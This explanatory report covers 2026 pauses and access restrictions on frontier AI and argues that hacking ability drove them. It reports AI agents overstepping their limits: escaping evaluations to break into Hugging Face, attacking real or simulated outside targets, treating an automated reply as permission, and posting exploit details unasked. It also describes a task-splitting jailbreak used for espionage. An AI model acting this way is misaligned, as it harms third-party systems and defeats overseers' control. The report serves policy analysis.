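# Pauses and access restrictions on frontier AI, and the part played by hacking ability

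## What a pause, a moratorium and an access restriction each stop

During 2026, developers and the US government began to hold back some frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two US companies at the centre of most cases, limited who could use new models, delayed releases and stopped some training runs. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. The reason companies and officials gave most often was the models' skill at finding software flaws and breaking into networks. The press and politicians have called many of these measures "pauses", although they stopped very different things and some stopped rather little.

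### The stages of a model's life

To train a model, developers first gather and clean huge amounts of text and other data. In pretraining, the model learns from that data and acquires its basic abilities. Developers then refine it, partly with examples that people have labelled and partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it based on how well it did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, pretraining needs so much computing power and data that policies on access to either affect it strongly.

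Once a version works, the company's own staff can put it to work inside the company before anyone else has access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment. Around the same time, the company tests the model, and sometimes a government body or outside specialists do too. The company may then release it to selected users first and to everyone later. As long as the model runs on servers the company controls, the company can filter requests or cut a user off. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy, and the release cannot be reversed.

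| Stage | What happens | Measures that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the model's abilities | Training pause; moratorium on training; licensing of training |
| Internal use | Staff use the model, including for research on its successor | Pacing rules, such as a waiting period |
| Testing | The company or outsiders look for dangerous abilities | Pre-release review |
| Release to selected users | Chosen organisations get access | Access restriction on who may use the model |
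| General release | Anyone can use the model through the company | Access restriction on abilities; licensing of release |
| Publication of weights | Anyone can run a private copy | Licensing beforehand; afterwards, no recall |

The stages overlap, and a company can act at several at once, as Anthropic did in November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of the company's announcement, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, imposed a 14-day wait before a new, more capable model may help with research on its successors, and held back general releases of new frontier models. Anthropic could lift any one of these measures and keep the others.

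### Six measures

A moratorium is a binding halt to a defined activity that a public authority or treaty imposes on everyone it covers. The United States has no moratorium on AI training. Its best-known research moratorium, which began in 2014, cut off federal money for certain experiments on viruses.

A training pause is a temporary stop to some or all of a model's training, usually imposed by the company that trains it. Anthropic, for example, postponed pretraining from November 2026 to January. That stop was only partial, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research inside the company continued.

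Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for progress slow enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up", as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small example of pacing. The tools that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July to help develop could also be used for pacing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees wanted the ability to slow down and did not ask for a stop or a pause. Pacing is easily mistaken for a pause, as in the headline of an opinion piece on Amodei's September essay, The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*.

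An access restriction limits who may use a finished model, or which of its abilities they may use, while development continues. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a June 2026 release that did both. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got the same model as Claude Fable 5, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

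In pre-release review, a government or outside body tests a model before it comes out. By May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to give early access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. All of these agreements are voluntary.

Under licensing, a developer needs official approval to train or release a model. The licensing authority can therefore block a release, which a reviewer may have no power to do even after finding a danger. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would introduce such a rule. Developers would submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

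### Five questions for every case

Because the names are used loosely, it is safer to ask what activity a measure stops, who decides on it and with what authority, what triggers it, whom it binds, and what ends it.

Perez, a law professor, proposes a related scheme for stopping AI systems that are already running. It covers what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. In Perez's reading, whose knowledge counts was the central issue in the June 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the government, because the two sides disagreed about who should have the final say on whether the models were safe.

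How a measure ends tends to get the least thought. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found a similar gap in treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment. The treaties Finke surveyed mainly set out how a state may leave before the goal is met, and none lists criteria for ending the whole treaty once it is met. Finke also separates a relaxation condition, which loosens a limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. Much of what happened in 2026 was relaxation, as access was restored in steps.

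### The gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 to 2017

Virus research offers a complete example of a moratorium, including its start, its end and the policy that replaced it. Gain-of-function experiments give a biological agent a new or stronger property. Some make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn whether the same change might occur in nature. In 2012 such work made headlines after two groups made the bird flu virus H5N1 transmissible between ferrets through the air. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, this prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

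The second stop came on 17 October 2014. The U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new federal money for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses (the latter two cause severe respiratory diseases) more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. This stopped only a narrow range of work. Researchers could still test naturally occurring strains, unless they expected the tests to strengthen the virus. They could also continue work on isolated viral genes, computer modelling and most flu surveillance.

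The White House science office and the health department made the decision and could enforce it because they controlled the grants and contracts. A series of biosafety incidents that year at the government's own laboratories prompted the decision.

How strictly the measure applied depended on how the research was funded, according to a U.S. Government (2014) list of questions and answers from that November. Officials stopped ongoing work under federal contracts. The pause was voluntary for ongoing work under federal grants, and officials only encouraged scientists with other funding to join it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, initially identified 18 projects that might be affected and wrote to the scientists who led them. The head of a funding agency could grant a written exception for research urgently necessary to public health or national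 security.

The pause was explicitly set to last until the government adopted a new policy on funding such work. Officials expected that to take less than a year, but it took thirty-eight months. On 19 December 2017 the health department issued its new framework, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause the same day. From then on, a department-level panel would review proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before any funding decision. This replaced the general pause with something close to licensing, though only for those who wanted federal money.

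The Congressional Research Service (CRS) called the measure a moratorium. On the strict definition, it was a moratorium only on new federal funding and contract work, and a request to everyone else. Even the federal funding it covered did not stop entirely. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that when the measure ended, Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said the agency had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments throughout. He argued from this that the new policy was not a major change. Scientists who had long warned about the research still opposed lifting the moratorium. Three years of deliberation had produced a procedure but no agreement on whether the experiments were worth their risk.

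### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, includes gain-of-function research in a footnote listing technologies that society had already paused. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories a week later, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count on the institute's page has since passed 31,000.

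The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance. The letter states that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and it did not address the use of existing models.

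Of the five questions, the request was specific about time but vague on nearly all the others. The letter does not explain how to measure "more powerful" or how to verify a stop. It was not binding, and no general pause followed. Later in 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but does not ask for a pause.

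People who took that risk seriously also criticised the six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a debate on pausing AI among forecasters and activists, nearly all of them worried about catastrophe, in which the organisers could find no one to argue for the letter's own proposal. Most participants thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might have stopped nothing. Computer chips would also keep improving during the pause, and companies could then use them all at once, replacing gradual progress with a jump, a problem usually called compute overhang. Rivals who ignored the pause, abroad or at home, would catch up with those who kept it. The one benefit was more time to learn how to control AI. The point about preparation is the most damaging to the letter as written, because a pause of fixed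 length stops a training run only if somebody would otherwise have started one during it. Finke raises a related problem for treaties, which is that developers who expect a limit to lapse on a known date can spend the wait preparing for a larger effort.

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its publication on 22 October 2025. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would have no fixed length and would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".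 The institute's own pages give two different signature counts, 71,390 and 134,015.

The two demands differed in what they would stop as well as for how long. In 2023 the signatories wanted to stop the development of models more powerful than one already on the market. The 2025 statement concerns a kind of system that nobody had built, so until someone set a threshold, a company could keep training stronger models without clearly breaching it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, includes a draft treaty that sets a threshold by limiting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

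Signatories disagreed about whether the statement was a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text, because a ban with conditions for lifting it is also a demand to meet those conditions.

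The conditions are demanding, and it is hard to tell when they have been met. Finke's comparison of ways to end a limit on AI helps explain why. Anyone can verify that six months have passed, but the danger may be just as great on the last day as on the first. Expert consensus should track the danger more closely, but somebody has to choose the experts and decide exactly what to ask them, and governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts they appointed. Public buy-in is also hard to establish. A poll that the institute released with the statement found 64% of Americans against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the statement doesn't set a level of support that would count as public consent.

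### Held back from the public, in use at the company

Both appeals were about development, whereas an access restriction applies to a finished model, which the developer still has. Access was restricted in this way well before 2026. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before it released GPT-4. During those months the model existed, but the public could not use it.

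A model can now do more for its owner in the meantime. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions that comply with any request, because the users are employees and refusals get in the way of research. Such a system may read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems. A model that customers cannot use may therefore be helping to build the next one released to them. It is uncertain how far safeguards drop inside companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, treats the idea of looser internal constraints as partly speculation, since outsiders can see so little.

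A developer can still earn some revenue from a model it withholds. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* expected companies to keep their strongest model internal, distil it (use it to train cheaper models) and sell those. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release. These are the opinions of a small group, but the commercial argument does not depend on how many people share them.

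Most legal duties begin when a company releases a model, so the law does little to limit what companies do with models internally. Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules, in force or proposed, as they stood in January 2026. One federal bill would give regulators no enforcement power over a system that was never released outside the company. California's and New York's statutes do cover internal use, but they don't define how "extensively" a company must use a model before the duties apply. The June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted internal access more than most restrictions do, because it also shut out the company's own foreign employees. But in Perez's account, the order restricted access and did not require Anthropic to stop training.

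A halt to training stops developers from building new models but lets the public keep using existing ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, sets out a plan of this kind, in which states would restrict new training above a compute threshold. An access restriction, by contrast, keeps a model from the public but may not delay its successor. UA.News reports that Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would legally require companies to assess risks not only before commercial release but also before each new training run and before internal use.

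## Why hacking ability became the trigger

AI models' hacking ability usually triggered the measures of 2026. Much of the public evidence about this ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, often before release.

### What the tests measure

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the challenges AISI grades as expert level. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

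Each challenge tests one skill, but a real intruder must chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete an attack from start to finish. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

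Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this as a sign that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. The results show that two companies now had a model that could finish the attack, but ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

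AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower", an industrial-systems range that the earlier version had not solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. A test result can therefore go out of date while the model's name stays the same, which is a problem for any rule that relies on one round of testing before release.

Both ranges were easier than most real targets because the model began with network access and faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The Decoder noted the same differences in its report on GPT-5.5. AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

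AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on the hardest so far, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim was to test whether a model can find an attack path by itself. AISI gave the models one goal, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and no further guidance.

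AISI spent five months building a hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

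Zero Energy still had no human defenders, only automated protection software, and AISI had turned off one of the Windows security features because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login credentials. These conditions made the task easier, but a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might have improved the models' results. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

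Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was more guarded. In remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which matters more than his first point for the many organisations without a capable security team.

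AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off. The results therefore show what a model can do for its developer, an official tester, or someone who has stolen it or found a reliable jailbreak (a way around its safeguards). It would do much less for an ordinary customer, because the safeguards would be on.

### How fast the ability grew

AISI measures progress by estimating how long a task a model can handle. The length of a task is the time a human expert would need for it. Using a set of narrow cyber tasks, AISI calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI then estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

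In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

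The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI leaves out. Data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply a similar 4.2 months.

The figures are much less reliable for the newest models. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under AISI's cap on how much text a model may process per task. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend. In December it said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow, but a slowdown would not show up in a test that the best models always pass.

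OpenAI saw the same rise in its own tests. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. In December the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach "high" cyber capability, Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

### What OpenAI must do at High and at Critical

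"High" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. These thresholds are meant to warn of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

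| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model automates entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Without human help, the model develops "functional zero-day exploits" for many hardened critical systems, or it devises and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies" from a general goal |
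| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment |
| AI self-improvement | The model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model fully automates AI research |

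A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a flaw.

The High threshold mainly governs release. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use the model. It must also protect the model from theft during development and, for cyber, guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale.

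At the Critical level, the duties apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The framework commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard and decides when it has met it. An internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are needed, and OpenAI's management can approve or reject the recommendation.

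*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, calls the High threshold for cyber "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". OpenAI's models nevertheless went from High to Critical in about seven months. The company first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September.

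OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra achieved a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it built complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found a sharp increase in capability. It included tests on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws.

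In August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. Whether this honoured its promise to halt is arguable. At that point the company had said only that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and by the time it confirmed the level, it also judged its safeguards good enough for release. On a literal reading, the duty to halt may never have applied, and OpenAI did more than the text required. That is to the company's credit, but it also means that the framework's wording gives little protection when a pause matters most, in the weeks when a model's level is still uncertain.

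### People who misuse a model, and models that act without permission

Hacking ability raises two fears that are often treated as one. The first is that people will use a released model to attack others. The second is that the model itself will break into systems without permission, perhaps while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI separates them in *Path to Astra* and notes that the second applies to internal development as well as to release.

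The best-known case of misuse became public in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to run an espionage campaign. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. To get past the safeguards, they split the work into innocent-looking pieces and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a few decisions per target.

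These figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in appearing vigilant and in having its model seen as powerful. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. The case is still good evidence for the first fear, because the attackers used a product on general sale with its safeguards on. The Jakarta Post reported in December 2026 that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

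Evidence for the second fear emerged in the summer of 2026, mostly from tests meant to measure the danger. In the most serious case, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a separate incident, AISI had asked agents to attack three simulated networks, given them live internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. In a small number of runs, agents acted against real targets. OpenAI counted 19 events, 2 involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

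AISI then paused its own highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design, and it could resume most of the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident points to a difficulty in measuring how well a model can hack. Testers remove the model's safeguards and give it an attacker's tools, and an unauthorised attack does the most damage under those conditions.

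AISI next tried to measure how often models do this, and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It gave the model a cyber evaluation and watched whether it attacked anything outside the test. A second AI system simulated the whole outside world, so nothing the model did could reach a real computer. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

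AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were part of the test, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even in runs where it had reasoned that probably nobody had read the question.

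Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported test results that ranked the two models in the opposite order from AISI's simulations. It gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether they would cheat by attacking them. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best keeps to what people intend.

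The tests differ enough for both results to be true. OpenAI modelled its test on the Hugging Face break-in, and had meanwhile trained Astra to respect security restrictions. AISI used other scenarios, with a simulated internet full of other people's software. It also warned that a model may behave differently if it notices that its surroundings are simulated, which could raise or lower the rate. Hacking ability is therefore easier to measure than conduct. The evaluators agree that Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, but they have not settled whether it is more likely to hack without permission.

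Access restrictions address the first fear. They may help slightly with the second, since a model with fewer users has fewer chances to overstep. But the agents in the Hugging Face and AISI incidents were working for a developer and a government laboratory, and restricting customer access would not have stopped either organization from running its test. The remedies in such cases are isolating the model from the internet, monitoring it, training it to stay within its instructions and, where those fall short, pausing the training or testing.

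### Why cyber moved policy more than biology did

OpenAI's models reached High in biology about seven months before they did in cyber. The company warned about biology in June 2025, and a month later it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High in that area. The biology rating led to stronger safeguards, but the product still went on sale. Cyber ratings in 2026 led to restricted releases and, in OpenAI's case, to interrupted training.

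One likely reason is that anyone can count software flaws, and a working attack on a test machine proves a model's ability without hurting anyone. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. It reported that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. OpenAI also reported working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Anthropic had made a similar case in April with the flaws that Mythos Preview's early users found.

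The evidence in biology is less clear. To establish that a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", researchers have to compare what people achieve with and without it, and nobody can responsibly run that experiment through to a finished weapon. AI self-improvement is also hard to establish, because one of OpenAI's two signs of a Critical model is progress at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months. By the time the company could confirm this, the acceleration would be well under way.

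Warnings about cyber were persuasive because software flaws can be counted. This does not fully explain why companies acted, since OpenAI rated a model High in biology without any such count.

It probably also mattered that the harm was close at hand. Governments were among the targets of AI-assisted attacks, and NCSC was telling organisations to fix flaws within hours. If policy had followed the worst possible outcome, biology would have come first. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model in biology could lead to millions of deaths, with "few available societal safeguards". No cyberattack mentioned in this report came near even the company's general definition of severe harm.

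The critique of OpenAI's framework contains an argument against reacting strongly to either kind of misuse. As long as a model runs on the company's own servers, small cases of misuse will probably come before large ones, and the company can notice them and withdraw the model. The espionage campaign fits this argument fairly well, since Anthropic detected it and closed the accounts. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. AISI found these models to be only four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability. The argument also does not apply to the second fear, because an agent that escapes from a test does its harm before the company has released a model it could withdraw.

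Early access for defenders best explains the form that most measures took. People who maintain software need the same flaw-finding skill as attackers, and a fix protects everyone who installs it. If defenders get a model first, they can repair some flaws before attackers find them. Blanket refusals would hinder defenders too. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work, and it set up separate access for vetted defenders. Far fewer customers of a general chatbot have a good reason to ask for help with dangerous pathogens, so a company can refuse that help to nearly everyone and still sell the product.

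Companies restrict access because of biological risks as well as hacking. The filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, to approved organisations because of biosecurity. GPT-Rosalind is meant for researchers who need detailed help with biology, so refusing them would defeat its purpose, and OpenAI chose to vet them as it vets security teams. Companies restrict access to vetted users when a risky ability has legitimate users they can identify.

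The benefit to defenders cannot explain why anyone would stop a training run, since a pause delays the defenders' tools too. In OpenAI's case, a simpler explanation is that its framework promises to halt development when a model reaches Critical in any of three areas, including biology, and cyber was the first area in which one of its models, Astra, reached that level.

Concerns about hacking and about losing control of AI were both part of the trigger, and treating them as rivals is misleading. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the slowdown: the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. A model that ignores its instructions is a manageable problem if it cannot break out of its test environment, but one that can break out may escape the monitoring on which every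 other safeguard depends. OpenAI had already listed this danger under cybersecurity in its framework in April 2025.

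## Claude Mythos Preview: a company decides who may use its model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, about fifty organisations would use it to look for flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. No law or official order required this restriction. Anthropic's own rules for dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it either, according to a footnote in the model's technical report, the *System Card* (2026). Anthropic chose the restriction and could decide when to lift it.

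### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of the model on 24 February, after its first ever 24-hour check on whether a model might damage the company's internal systems. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three of the model's finds, all since patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also linked several flaws in the Linux kernel into an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

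The third example, an experiment with the Firefox browser, is closest to what worried Anthropic. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that their greatest concern was the model's skill at turning flaws into the parts of an attack and combining those parts into a complete one. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found flaws in Firefox but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, and it reliably built working exploits. Almost every success used the same two bugs, but Mythos Preview still beat the older models after Anthropic removed those bugs. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer.

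Anthropic worried more about people misusing the model than about the model disobeying, although it had seen some disobedience. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic rated the overall risk of the model acting against its developers' wishes as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It said it withheld general release largely because of the model's hacking skill.

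Anthropic also expected other companies to build similar models before long, so it presented the restriction as a head start for defenders. It never claimed that it could stop the ability from spreading.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Their contracts limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure individual devices and stage practice break-ins.

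Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text by which AI companies bill. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

Anthropic monitors the partners with probes, which are small classifiers that flag suspicious use. The probes cover three kinds of request. Some, such as writing a computer worm, almost never have an innocent purpose. Others, such as developing exploits, have legitimate uses but could do great harm. The last group, which includes searching for flaws, is usually harmless. On a public model, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and much of the second. It blocked nothing for Glasswing partners, because defenders sometimes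 need to build an exploit to prove that a flaw matters. The safety of the arrangement therefore depended on which partners Anthropic picked and how carefully they handled their access.

The first terms also required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic began letting partners share what they found with regulators, industry bodies and the public, subject to the usual rules on responsible disclosure. The change mattered to outsiders who ran the same software as a partner and had no other way to learn of its flaws.

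### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The update's figures count different things. A "serious" flaw here is one rated high or critical, the top two grades of severity.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 271 | Flaws that Mozilla found and fixed in Firefox 150 while testing the model | Mozilla, as relayed by Anthropic |
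| 2,000 | Bugs that Cloudflare found in its most important systems, 400 of them serious | Cloudflare, as relayed by Anthropic |
| More than 10,000 | Serious flaws across the software of about 50 partners | Partners' results, totalled by Anthropic |
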